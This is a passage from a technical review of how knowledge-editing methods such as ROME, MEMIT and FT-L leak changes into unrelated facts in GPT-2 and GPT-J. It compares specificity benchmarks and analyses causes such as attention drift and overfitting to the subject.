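| GPT-2 XL, FT-L | 71 | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 | 62 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 45 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| GPT-J, FT-L | 79 | 54 | 25 |
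| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |

With the added sentence, GPT-2 XL edited by ROME gives the edit target a higher probability than the true answer on 86% of the prompts about other subjects. On CounterFact, ROME scores best in GPT-2-medium and MEMIT scores best in the two larger models, but on CounterFact+, FT-L scores best in all three. The 99% confidence intervals are only about one percentage point wide, so chance does not explain these differences.

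Spreading the edit over several layers, as MEMIT does, helps somewhat. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scores 18 points higher than ROME on CounterFact+, but still 20 points below the unedited model. In GPT-J, its advantage over ROME is smaller, at 7 points.

ROME's score on CounterFact+ rises with model size, from 11% in GPT-2-medium to 14% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J. The unedited models' scores rise too, and exceed ROME's by 35, 38 and 30 points respectively. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw preliminary signs that specificity improves in larger models, but could not tell whether the loss of specificity would disappear in very large ones.

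### Changes across the whole vocabulary

To cover words other than the true object and the edit target, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure that they call Neighbourhood KL Divergence. For each prompt it is

Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P′(w))

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, P is the unedited model's probability and P′ the edited model's. The result is zero if the edit changes nothing. Both models receive the same prompt, including the added sentence in CounterFact+. The measure therefore leaves out any change that the sentence causes in the unedited model.

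The table shows the divergence in millionths, together with the Magnitude in percentage points.

| Model and method | Magnitude, CounterFact | Magnitude, CounterFact+ | KL, CounterFact | KL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 5 | 8 | – | – |
| GPT-2 XL, FT-L | 3 | 1 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 4 | −38 | 1.5 | 33 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 5 | −6 | 0.29 | 9.0 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 7 | 11 | – | – |
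| GPT-J, FT-L | 7 | 9 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 5 | −12 | 3.5 | 18 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 7 | −2 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

In GPT-2 XL, the added sentence increases the divergence by a factor of about 22 for ROME and 31 for MEMIT, but only 1.3 for FT-L. On the original CounterFact prompts, ROME and MEMIT have much lower divergences than FT-L in this model, so using the whole vocabulary would not have exposed the leak without new prompts. The more serious gap in the neighbourhood test was therefore that its prompts did not mention the edited subject.

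FT-L's lead is also less consistent by this measure. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT has a slightly lower divergence than FT-L on CounterFact+ (9.0 against 9.5), even though MEMIT's Neighbourhood Score is lower. This may be because FT-L slightly changes the probabilities of many words, while MEMIT's change favours the edit target.

The absolute values are far too small to be ordinary KL divergences. If the divergence is D, the changes in probability, added up over all tokens, can be at most √(2D). The reported D for ROME in GPT-J is 0.000018, which would allow a total change of 0.6 percentage points. But the Magnitude on the same prompts falls from 11 points in the unedited model to −12 in the edited one, a change of 23 points. That requires an average divergence of at least 0.026, over a thousand times the printed value.

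Averaging over the vocabulary would explain this. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues wrote their evaluation code in PyTorch, whose KL function divides the sum by the number of elements by default. According to the documentation, the result is not the true KL divergence. GPT-2 and GPT-J have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so if the code used this default, the true values would be about 50,000 times larger, or roughly 0.9 for ROME, 0.5 for MEMIT and 0.26 for FT-L in GPT-J with the added sentence.

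Those values would be plausible. For comparison, Liu, Xu and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.43 after 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on prompts without an added sentence. The explanation is an inference, but a constant factor would not change the ratios between methods or between the two tests.

### FT-L's weaker edits

FT-L's better scores on CounterFact+ do not make it a better editor overall. Its edits often fail on rewordings of their own fact, and edits like that are also less likely to affect a differently worded prompt about someone else. An editor that did nothing would get the unedited model's score on CounterFact+, which is better than that of all three methods.

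FT-L's results in GPT-2-medium are consistent with such a trade-off, with stronger generalisation accompanied by more damage to other subjects. Meng and colleagues found that it succeeded on 68.5% of paraphrases, considerably more than in the larger models. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that it lowered the ordinary Neighbourhood Score from 75% to 52%, before they added any distractor. A fair comparison of leakage would need editors that do equally well on paraphrases, and the two papers do not make that comparison.

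Even so, the methods fail in different ways. In GPT-2-medium, FT-L's score falls by 31 points when the edited statement is added to the prompt, almost the same as the unedited model's 29. Most of FT-L's damage there is present whether or not the prompt mentions the subject. ROME's score falls by 61 points, and almost all of its damage appears only when the statement is added, as one would expect from an edit that acts through a subject key.

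### How much of the fall is leakage

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that this may be recency bias, a tendency to favour answers that appeared recently in the prompt. For example, the sentence about Darrieux ends in "English", and the next blank should be filled with a language.

A simple correction is to subtract the unedited model's fall from each editor's. In GPT-J the unedited model loses 20 points, which leaves 26 of ROME's 46 points, 22 of MEMIT's 42 and 5 of FT-L's 25. In GPT-2 XL the correction leaves 36 points for ROME, 19 for MEMIT and 7 for FT-L. The added sentence alone therefore accounts for more than 40% of ROME's fall in each model, but the remainder is still large.

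The unedited GPT-J passes 63% of CounterFact+ prompts, and the ROME-edited model passes 33%. ROME therefore causes failures on at least 30 of every 63 prompts that the unedited model passes, or nearly half. In GPT-2 XL, the minimum is 38 of every 52, or almost three quarters. For FT-L, the minimum is 9 of every 63 in GPT-J and 14 of every 52 in GPT-2 XL.

The size of the drop after a ROME edit also makes it unlikely that the added sentence is the main cause. In the edited model, adding the sentence turns the true answer's average lead of 5 points over the edit target into a deficit of 12. In the unedited GPT-J, the same sentence raises the lead from 7 to 11 points, even though more prompts fail. Perhaps the sentence shows the model what type of answer to give, so it assigns more probability to both candidates.

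These corrections still assume that the sentence and the edit act separately. CounterFact+ prompts name the edit target as well as the subject, so the model might copy "English" from the prompt, and copying and leakage could reinforce each other. Suppose that "French" is 3 points ahead of "English" in logits after the Montesquieu prompt. Adding the word "English" to the prompt raises that answer by 2 points, and the edit raises it by another 2. Neither is enough alone, but together they put "English" ahead by 1 point. Since the unedited model passes this prompt, both corrections would attribute the whole failure to the edit. However, the edited model would have answered correctly if the prompt had mentioned Darrieux but not English.

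To separate these effects, researchers could compare edited and unedited models on three kinds of added sentence:

| Added sentence | Edited subject | Edit target |
|---|---|---|
| Danielle Darrieux was an actress. | present | absent |
| The mother tongue of George Orwell is English. | absent | present |
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. | present | present |

If the edit leaks even without copying, the sentence about Darrieux's profession should lower the edited model's score much more than the unedited model's. The sentence about Orwell should affect both models about equally, because the edit has little gain there. Any further fall with the combined sentence would show how much copying and the edit reinforce each other.

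Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report results only for the combined sentence. The hackathon prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" mentions the edited subject but not "Rome", so the model could not have copied its answer from the prompt. Leakage can therefore occur without copying, but one example is not enough to tell how much of the fall on CounterFact+ is due to leakage of this kind. Another way to test for leakage without naming the edit target is to ask about other facts concerning the edited subject, such as Darrieux's profession.

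## Tests on other facts about the edited subject, 2023–2025

A same-subject test uses prompts about other facts concerning the edited subject, such as Danielle Darrieux's profession after an edit to her mother tongue. Researchers built five such tests between 2023 and 2025. In the two most easily compared, GPT-J ranked the right answer above the edit target on about 80% of prompts before editing, but on 7% and 12% after ROME edits. GPT-J's neighbourhood scores remained at about 80% after the same edits.

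Every same-subject test depends on a judgement about which facts the edit should leave unchanged. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, its country should change to Italy, but its colour should stay the same. Other cases are less clear, and the five tests treat them differently.

### Other attribution

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, pointed out that Meng and colleagues had described essence drift without explicitly evaluating it. They added a test called "other attribution", which covers attributes of the subject that the edit did not target. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), a survey of the pitfalls of editing, gives the example that an edit making Lionel Messi a basketball player should not change his nationality. Yao and colleagues also included "distract neighbour", a distractor test modelled on CounterFact+. The survey's example of a prompt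 for this test is "Windows 11 is a product of Google. Office 365, developed by".

They define specificity as the share of prompts on which the edited and unedited models make the same prediction, so an unedited model scores 100%. The table gives their results for GPT-J, in per cent. Unlike the other methods, SERAC leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores edits separately and uses a classifier to detect whether a prompt concerns one of them.

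| Method | Neighbourhood, CounterFact | Other attribution | Distract neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 93.6 | 78.9 | 50.4 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 86.8 | 60.5 |
| MEND | 93.8 | 73.5 | 33.0 |
| SERAC | 98.9 | 99.5 | 39.2 |

Yao and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that current methods "excel" at other attribution and change only the target characteristic. ROME changed 21% of the predictions about the edited subject but only 6% of those about its neighbours, and MEMIT changed 13% and 3%. SERAC changed less than 1% of the predictions about the edited subject, so a much better result was possible. But SERAC did badly on the distractor test, perhaps because its classifier detected the edited statement at the start of the prompt.

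### Relation Specificity in RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), started from the opposite concern, that edits change too little. For example, an edit that makes Johnny Depp the father of Jack Depp should also make Lily-Rose Depp Jack's sister. They call such implied changes ripple effects. Most of the six criteria in their benchmark, RippleEdits, check whether an edit also changes the related facts that it should.

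The sixth criterion, Relation Specificity, tests facts about the edited subject that the edit should not affect. For example, giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not change the answer to "The date of birth of Prince is". The model generates up to 20 tokens and passes if they include the right answer or another name for it. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the score before editing is in effect 100%.

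The edits fall into three sets. The recent set inserts facts that had recently entered Wikidata, the random set changes facts about randomly chosen subjects, and the popular set changes facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. GPT-J's Relation Specificity after ROME edits was 60.0% on the recent set, 39.4% on the random set and 22.3% on the popular set. After MEMIT edits, it was 42.2%, 39.9% and 24.8%, respectively. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also evaluates edits with Relation Specificity on the popular set.

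These scores do not show whether a model that missed the right answer gave the edit target, another wrong answer or no definite answer. The next three tests compare the right answer directly with the edit target.

### R-Specificity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, extended CounterFact. They sorted its subjects into people, places, organisations and products, and wrote several prompts by hand for each category, using only relations that never occur in CounterFact. One prompt is "Lionel Messi plays for the club called".

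The reference answer is the one to which the unedited model gave the highest probability, whether or not it is true. A prompt passes if the edited model still gives that answer a higher probability than it gives the edit target. The unedited model therefore always scores 100%.

In GPT-J, R-Specificity was 48.5% after ROME edits and 89.1% after FT-L edits. ROME scored similarly in the other two models, with 41.1% in GPT-2 XL and 53.6% in Llama-2-7B. In a smaller run on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scored 61.3%, so spreading the edit over several layers appeared to reduce the leak without removing it.

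### EVOKE

In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) suspected that an edited model learns to produce the edit target whenever a prompt contains part of the edit prompt. Their benchmark, EVOKE, tests the parts separately. One of its 1,489 edits changes the musician Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia. The table shows one prompt from each of three tests and GPT-J's results on the whole test. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the right answer is more probable than the edit target. The last three columns give the target's average probability, also in per cent.

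| Prompt | Score, unedited | Score, ROME | Score, MEMIT | Target, unedited | Target, ROME | Target, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The profession of Spike Hughes is | 80.4 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 0.6 | 54.2 | 33.5 |
| Max Mosley originates from | 84.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | 64.8 | 32.6 | 39.3 | 4.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 |

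The same-subject test, in the first row, has only 458 prompts. The unedited model passes 368 of them, the ROME-edited models 31 and the MEMIT-edited models 81. Chance could shift these percentages by a few points, which is too little to explain the drops of about 74 points for ROME and 63 for MEMIT.

ROME raises the probability of the edit target about two and a half times as much in the same-subject prompts, which do not contain the target, as in the distractor prompts, which do. Strong leakage therefore does not require copying the target from the prompt. In the distractor prompts, the question is about someone else, whose name gives the model other information to use.

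An edit could act less strongly on "The profession of Spike Hughes is" than on "Spike Hughes originates from", because the first prompt puts the relation before the subject. The scores show that any such difference was usually too small to stop the leak, at least where the prompts followed this pattern.

The right answer also lost more probability than the target's rise would explain. Its average probability in GPT-J fell from 7.0% to 1.8% after ROME edits. If the probabilities of all other words had shrunk proportionally as the target's rose to 54%, the right answer would have kept about 3.2%. For MEMIT, the same calculation gives 4.7%, but the observed average was 2.9%. These estimates are rough because they use averages over many prompts, but the gap suggests that the edits weakened the subject's other facts as well as promoting the target.

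FT-L again did much less damage, with a same-subject score of 77.1%, but its edits succeeded on only 45% of paraphrases. Yao and colleagues report just 12.9% for FT-L on other attribution, but their FT-L is a different method because they removed the limit on how much the weights could change.

GPT-J's three distractor scores are within two points of its results on CounterFact+. Both benchmarks take their questions from CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, so the agreement mainly shows that two groups got nearly the same results from similar material.

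The one exception is MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, which scores 20.6% instead of the 32% it scored on CounterFact+. The unedited model and ROME score within three points of their CounterFact+ results. Zhang and colleagues had found that MEMIT's default settings often failed to insert the fact in this model, so they raised its limit on the size of the change from 0.75 to 1.25. Some of MEMIT's apparent advantage over ROME in GPT-2 XL may therefore have come from making weaker edits.

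### The Relation Score

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combined CounterFact with false facts about popular Wikipedia subjects to obtain 1,683 edits. Its Relation Score tests other facts about the edited subject. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model must complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is", and the prompt passes if the true colour is more probable than "New York". Its Distract Neighbourhood Score works like CounterFact+, with prompts such as "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in".

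The results for GPT-J, in per cent, are close to EVOKE's:

| Method | Relation Score | Neighbourhood Score | Distract Neighbourhood Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.7 | 82.4 | 62.0 |
| ROME | 11.9 | 80.3 | 30.4 |
| MEMIT | 25.8 | 81.4 | 38.0 |
| PMET | 27.7 | 81.5 | 39.8 |

On the Relation Score prompts, ROME-edited models gave the edit target an average probability of 48.4% and the correct answer 3.3%. The MEMIT row comes from the paper's main results. Another table in the paper gives MEMIT a Relation Score of 17.4 in GPT-J, but that row appears to be a copying error because all its scores match those for Llama-3-8B.

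Wang and colleagues also tested other models, and the Relation Score fell sharply in all of them:

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 85.7 | 19.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.7 | 29.4 | 17.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.9 | 34.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 83.8 | 15.1 | 35.2 |

MEMIT leaks less than ROME in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but more in the two larger Llama models. In EVOKE, MEMIT also leaks more than ROME in Llama-2-7B, lowering the same-subject score from 97.4% to 23.4%, while ROME lowers it to 45.6%. Spreading an edit over several layers, as MEMIT does, therefore does not reliably reduce leakage. Larger models do not reliably leak less either, since GPT-NeoX has the most parameters and nearly the lowest score with ROME.

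The damage was much smaller when the model chose between supplied answers. Wang and colleagues put the edited statement before questions from PIQA, a multiple-choice test of physical common sense. GPT-J's accuracy was 74.1% before editing and 74.4% after ROME edits, while GPT-NeoX's fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. Even if an edit makes a model much more likely to generate "New York", the model can still choose correctly between two answers that don't mention it.

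### Opposite names for the same tests

"Relation Specificity" means a same-subject test in RippleEdits and a neighbourhood test in EVOKE. "Subject Specificity" means a same-subject test in EVOKE and a neighbourhood test in *Relation Also Knows*. The table shows which names refer to the same kind of test.

| Work | Same subject, different relation | Different subject, same relation | Edited statement placed first |
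|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Other attribution | Locality | Distract neighbour |
| Cohen and colleagues | Relation Specificity | – | – |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | R-Specificity (Relation Specificity) | S-Specificity (Subject Specificity) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Subject Specificity | Relation Specificity | Prefix Distraction |
| Wang and colleagues | Relation Score | Neighbourhood Score | Distract Neighbourhood Score |

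EVOKE names each test after the part of the edit that the prompt keeps, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the subject or the relation alone could trigger the target. The other papers name each test after the part that changes. ROME scores 6.8% on EVOKE's test of a subject's other relations. Its 79.6% on "Relation Specificity" comes from prompts that keep the relation, so it doesn't show that ROME hardly affects the subject's other relations.

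### Why the scores range from 7% to 79%

All five tests ask GPT-J about the edited subject's other facts after a ROME edit, yet the scores differ by more than 70 points.

| Test | Reference answer | Unedited | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other attribution | unedited model's prediction | 100 | 78.9 |
| RippleEdits, recent | true answer, if the model knew it | 100 | 60.0 |
| R-Specificity | unedited model's first choice | 100 | 48.5 |
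| RippleEdits, random | true answer, if the model knew it | 100 | 39.4 |
| RippleEdits, popular | true answer, if the model knew it | 100 | 22.3 |
| Relation Score | true answer | 79.7 | 11.9 |
| EVOKE, same subject | true answer | 80.4 | 6.8 |

The different baselines account for only a few percentage points of the gap. If EVOKE counted only the 368 prompts that the unedited model passes, ROME's score would be at most 8.4% (31 of 368). The same adjustment would raise the Relation Score to at most 15.0%. Both would still be far below the 48.5% for R-Specificity.

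The choice of reference answer probably matters more. In R-Specificity, the reference answer is the model's most probable word before the edit, so it starts ahead of the edit target. In the Relation Score and EVOKE, the reference is the true answer, which starts with an average probability of only 9% and 7% respectively and may already be behind several other words. An edit of the same strength can overturn a small lead more easily than a large one.

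RippleEdits scores free text, which makes it more lenient than EVOKE in one respect. A model that completed "The profession of Spike Hughes is" with "Philadelphia musician" would pass, because the right answer appears within 20 tokens. In EVOKE, the model would fail the same prompt if it gave "Philadelphia" a higher probability than "musician". This could explain why scores are higher on RippleEdits' popular set than on EVOKE, even though EVOKE's same-subject prompts come from that set.

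The choice of subjects may also affect the scores. The three lowest scores come from tests that use only or mostly well-known subjects. Within RippleEdits, which scores all subjects the same way, ROME does 17 points worse on popular subjects than on random ones, possibly because facts about famous subjects are more strongly encoded in a model and changing them requires a stronger edit. None of the five papers tests this explanation.

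Other attribution still gives an unusually mild result, more likely because its questions differ than because its criterion is lenient. The criterion can be lenient, because a top prediction such as "the" may stay the same even when the edit makes the target more likely than the right answer. But ROME gave the target an average probability of about half in both EVOKE and the Relation Score, so the target must often have become the top prediction on those prompts, which even this criterion would count as a change.

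### Which facts should change with the edit

Leakage is an unwanted effect of an edit, so measuring it requires deciding which effects are wanted. Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for 54 relations, listing the other relations that depend on each one. For example, an edit that changes who someone's mother is can also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. The tests of ripple effects cover facts involving the listed relations, and Relation Specificity covers the subject's remaining facts.

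Even family relations are hard to sort this way. Cohen and colleagues illustrate Relation Specificity by saying that giving Prince a new sibling should not change his mother. But when explaining how they generated the data, they use the same two relations as an example of a dependency, because the mother of someone's sibling is also that person's mother. Both examples are reasonable. If a stranger becomes Prince's full sibling, either Prince or the stranger must get a new mother, and the edit does not specify which. If they become half-siblings, neither needs a new mother.

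Wang and colleagues removed test questions that GPT-4 judged to be related to the edit. In their example, an edit changes the chemist Carl Bosch's citizenship from German to Canadian. A model might reasonably place his birth in Canada too, so the test should exclude his birthplace. It should include his gender, because a change of citizenship gives no reason to revise it. Zhang and colleagues required the right answer to be unrelated to the edit target. Liu, Liu and colleagues chose relations that are absent from CounterFact, which prevents overlap with the edited relations, but their tests can still include facts that follow from the edit.

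*ThinkEval* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, "deep editing", which can require related facts to change too. A fact counts as edited up to n steps only if nobody can recover the old version from the model's remaining knowledge in n or fewer steps of reasoning. If an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still describes it as standing beside the Seine, the edit would fail, because anyone who knows where the Seine flows could work out that the tower is in Paris.

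These disagreements affect borderline cases, but ROME scores poorly overall however they are resolved. On RippleEdits' popular set, GPT-J made only 5.5% of the logically required changes after ROME edits and kept 22.3% of the facts that should have stayed the same. An edit that changed the right facts and left the others alone would score well on both measures.

EVOKE's multi-hop questions gave similarly mixed results. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the answer to "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?" should change to Jobs's college. ROME helped with such questions, raising the average probability of the correct new answer in GPT-J from 5.2% to 18.0%. But it raised the probability of the edit target, "Steve Jobs" in this example, from 0.3% to 41.0%, so the edited model was more likely to repeat the target than to answer correctly.

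### Messi's native language and his club

Liu, Liu and colleagues give an example that is harder to classify. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL give Chinese as Lionel Messi's native language. Before the edit, the model completed "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" with "FC Barcelona". After it, the model gave "Shanghai Shenhua", a Chinese club.

They treat this as an error because a player's native language does not determine his club, and footballers often play abroad. The edit was meant to change one fact, and that change does not make "FC Barcelona" false. On this reading, the new answer is leakage, even though it names a real football club.

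The other reading is that the model made a plausible guess. Chinese clubs employ many more native speakers of Chinese than Spanish clubs do, so learning that a player is one of them should make a Chinese club more likely. But the guess is reasonable only if the model's knowledge of the player's club was weak compared with the evidence from his language. Suppose, for illustration, that the model considered Barcelona 500 times as likely as Shanghai Shenhua, and that 90% of Shenhua's players but only 1% of Barcelona's are native speakers of Chinese. The new information then favours Shenhua by a factor of 90, and Barcelona remains ahead by more than five to one. If only 0.1% of Barcelona's players were native speakers, the factor would be 900 and Shenhua would take the lead.

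GPT-2 XL may also have barely distinguished native language from nationality. Before the edit, it completed "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" with "Argentine", which is a nationality. If so, changing his language to Chinese could have led the model to treat Messi as Chinese more generally. That would explain the new club, but it would also mean that the edit had changed more than the requested fact.

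The R-Specificity score might not count this case as a failure, because it compares the original first choice, "FC", with the edit target, "Chinese". The prompt passes if the edited model ranks "Shanghai" first but still gives "FC" a higher probability than "Chinese". The Relation Score and EVOKE use the same kind of comparison, so their failures mostly involve answers that no sensible inference would produce, such as a colour of "New York" or a profession of "Philadelphia". In RippleEdits, however, any answer that omits the original fact fails, even if it is a plausible guess.

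One way to separate inference from leakage is to put the new fact in an unedited model's prompt and see which other answers change. Cohen and colleagues did this by starting prompts with "Imagine that" followed by the edited fact. On RippleEdits' popular set, LLaMA-7B kept 78.0% of the answers that should not change when the new fact was in the prompt, but only 20.6% after ROME edits. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the figures were 74.4% and 50.8%. On the recent set, GPT-NeoX kept about 80% either way. Each score covers only the edits that worked for that method, so the questions are not exactly the same. Still, for popular subjects, ROME changed many answers that stayed the same when the new fact was only in the prompt.

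## How the leak travels from the edited layer to the answer

The gain explains why an edit reaches prompts about the subject's other facts, but not why the model gives "Philadelphia" as Spike Hughes's profession. The model produces its answer at the final token, and only attention moves information there from the subject. In principle, the layers after the edit could select only the information relevant to the question.

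Researchers have offered four explanations of why this selection often fails. The first, from 2024, blames the search for the value vector.

### Overfitting to the subject

Zhang and colleagues call this problem editing overfit and attribute it to the small number of examples in the search, all of which pair the edit prompt with the same answer. They built EVOKE to test whether part of the edit prompt is enough to trigger the target.

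Whether the subject or the relation triggers the target depends on the editing method. In GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the neighbourhood score from 79.6% to 40.8%, and MEND lowered it to 44.7%. Both also did badly on the same-subject test, so either the relation or the subject could trigger the target. ROME left the neighbourhood score at 77.2% but cut the same-subject score from 85.6% to 21.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT overfit to the subject alone.

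The gain is low on neighbourhood prompts whatever the value vector is, so this contrast shows only that the leak depends on the subject. It does not show that a shortage of examples caused the leak.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test with MEMIT by changing the examples. When they used five paraphrases of the edited fact, each with a random prefix, the results got worse on every test except the paraphrase test. When they instead added five other facts about the same subject, such as Microsoft's headquarters being in Redmond, the results improved on all four of their overfitting tests. Inserting many facts in one batch made little difference, because each fact still had only its own few examples. The results seem to depend on whether any example pairs the subject with a different answer.

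The extra facts resembled the prompts in the same-subject test, and this similarity may account for part of the improvement on that test. It is less likely to explain the improvement on distractor prompts, which ask about other people and places.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, looked for overfitting inside GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, using 100 edits. Early in the search for v*, they measured how strongly the loss depended on the vectors in later layers. The dependence peaked at the last token of the subject and the last token of the relation. They infer that the search could have reached the target through either token.

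They then repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing before and after editing, adding noise to the prompt and restoring one MLP output at a time. After editing, restoring the output at the subject's last token had a far larger effect than before, while the effect at the relation's last token grew much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit creates a "subject-dominant shortcut", which they define as

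P(o* | s, r) ≈ P(o* | s)

In words, the edited model gives the target about the same probability whatever the relation is.

The tracing result doesn't establish this. Adding noise to the subject's tokens changes the key that enters the edited matrix, which largely removes the edit, and restoring the edited layer's output puts v* back. Tracing would therefore show a large effect at the subject even if the edit worked only with the right relation. The definition also overstates the problem. In Wang and colleagues' tests of ROME on GPT-J, the target's average probability was 99.4% on the edit prompt and 48.4% on prompts about other relations, so the relation still mattered considerably, but far less than it should have.

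### Attention weights and what attention reads

An edit can reach the final token in two ways. In each attention head, the final token assigns a weight to every token up to and including itself, and the head adds up what it reads from them in proportion to those weights. Let a be the weight on the subject's last token and c the content that the head reads there. The subject then contributes ac to the head's output. If the edit changes these to a′ and c′, the contribution changes by

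a′c′ − ac = a(c′ − c) + (a′ − a)c′

The first term is the effect of different content read with the old weight. The second is the effect of attention drift.

Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.2, and the edit raises the content's support for the target from 1 to 5. Without drift, the subject's contribution rises from 0.2 to 1. If drift doubles the weight to 0.4, the contribution rises to 2 instead. Because the weights in a head add up to 1, this drift also leaves the other tokens with 0.6 to share instead of 0.8, so the head reads less from, for example, Montesquieu's name in a distractor prompt.

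The same altered vector can change both how much an attention head attends to each token and what information it copies, because the model computes both from the tokens' vectors. An experiment that measures only the head's output can't distinguish the two changes.

### Evidence for attention drift

Wang and colleagues traced the leak in GPT-J after ROME edits. They ran the edited model on distractor prompts and saved the outputs of its modules. Then they ran the unedited model on the same prompts, inserting only saved outputs from six neighbouring layers at one token.

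The full edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Inserting MLP outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and inserting attention outputs by up to 3.74. The MLP result is less informative because outputs from around the edited layer contain the edit itself. The harmful attention outputs were at the last token, in the middle and upper layers, and reproduced about 70% of the damage on their own. The two figures add up to more than the total because both effects are steps in the same process, with the altered MLP output changing what attention later delivers. Results were similar for same-subject prompts.

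This is causal evidence that attention outputs carry the leak. It doesn't show whether the cause is different attention weights or different content, because the saved outputs include both.

Wang and colleagues compared the attention weights before and after each edit. The more the final token's weights changed, the more probable the edit target was (a correlation of 0.49 on distractor prompts and 0.62 on same-subject prompts). The change in attention to the subject's last token predicted this probability better than changes elsewhere (0.55 against 0.49, and 0.53 against 0.42). The length of the edited hidden vector was a poor predictor (0.01 and 0.31).

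These correlations can't establish the direction of causation. A stronger edit could raise both the attention weights and the target's probability, even if the weights had no effect on that probability. A correlation of 0.62 also leaves more than 60% of the variance unexplained.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues ran the edited model but replaced its attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model. The altered content could still reach the final token, but only through the old weights. In the best range of layers, the target's probability fell by 54.0% on distractor prompts and 89.6% on same-subject prompts. They got nearly the same result by restoring only the final token's attention scores for the subject's last token.

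If these reductions hold for the averages over all the test prompts, the target's average probability would fall from 24.9% to about 11% on distractor prompts and from 48.4% to about 5% on same-subject prompts. On similar prompts in EVOKE, unedited GPT-J gave the target 4.6% and 0.6%, respectively, so restoring the weights would undo roughly two thirds of the rise on distractor prompts and nine tenths on same-subject prompts.

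The corresponding figures for the right answer are harder to use. Wang and colleagues report that its probability rose by 739% on same-subject prompts. A rise of that size from the average of 3.3% would give almost 28%, about three times the unedited model's 8.8%. They may have used a subset of prompts where the probability started lower.

Drift is clearly a cause of the leak in GPT-J and not just a sign of it, but it may not be the only cause. The edit also replaces whatever the layer used to supply about the subject, and restoring attention weights can't bring that back. Wang and colleagues suggest that edits may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject, which would help explain why their remedy for drift works only partly on same-subject prompts.

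### Editing without training the attention weights

Wang and colleagues also suspected that drift arises because the search for v* can easily raise the target's probability by making the subject's vector attract attention. To test this, they made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL while blocking the gradients that pass through the attention weights, so the search could improve only the content that attention reads.

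About half of the edits still gave the target a probability above 95%. Wang and colleagues called these facts easy to edit and the others hard. The table compares the two groups, with values in per cent.

| Facts | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Unedited | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Easy | ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Easy | ROME, gradients blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
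| Hard | Unedited | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| Hard | ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Hard | ROME, gradients blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

For the easy facts, blocking the gradients removed about 60% of the fall in the distractor score and lowered the paraphrase score by nine points. Ordinary ROME had evidently used attention for these edits even though it wasn't necessary. For the hard facts, blocking weakened the edits, which may explain some of the improvement on distractors. Ordinary ROME also produced more drift for facts that were harder to edit with the gradients blocked, with a correlation of 0.75.

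Blocking the gradients stops the search from optimizing through the attention weights, but the weights can still change when the subject's vector does. The remaining 16-point gap between the easy edits and the unedited model could therefore come from these unintended changes, from altered content, or from both.

### One mask that reverses many edits

Wang and colleagues treat drift as a fault that a better edit could avoid. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT edits work through excess attention. If so, reducing that attention should also weaken the edits.

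Holmov and colleagues trained a mask, a grid of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the edit target, removed few weights and kept behaviour close to the unedited model's. For ROME, one mask had to work for 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix. They then tested it on 1,700 new edits with the same ten relations.

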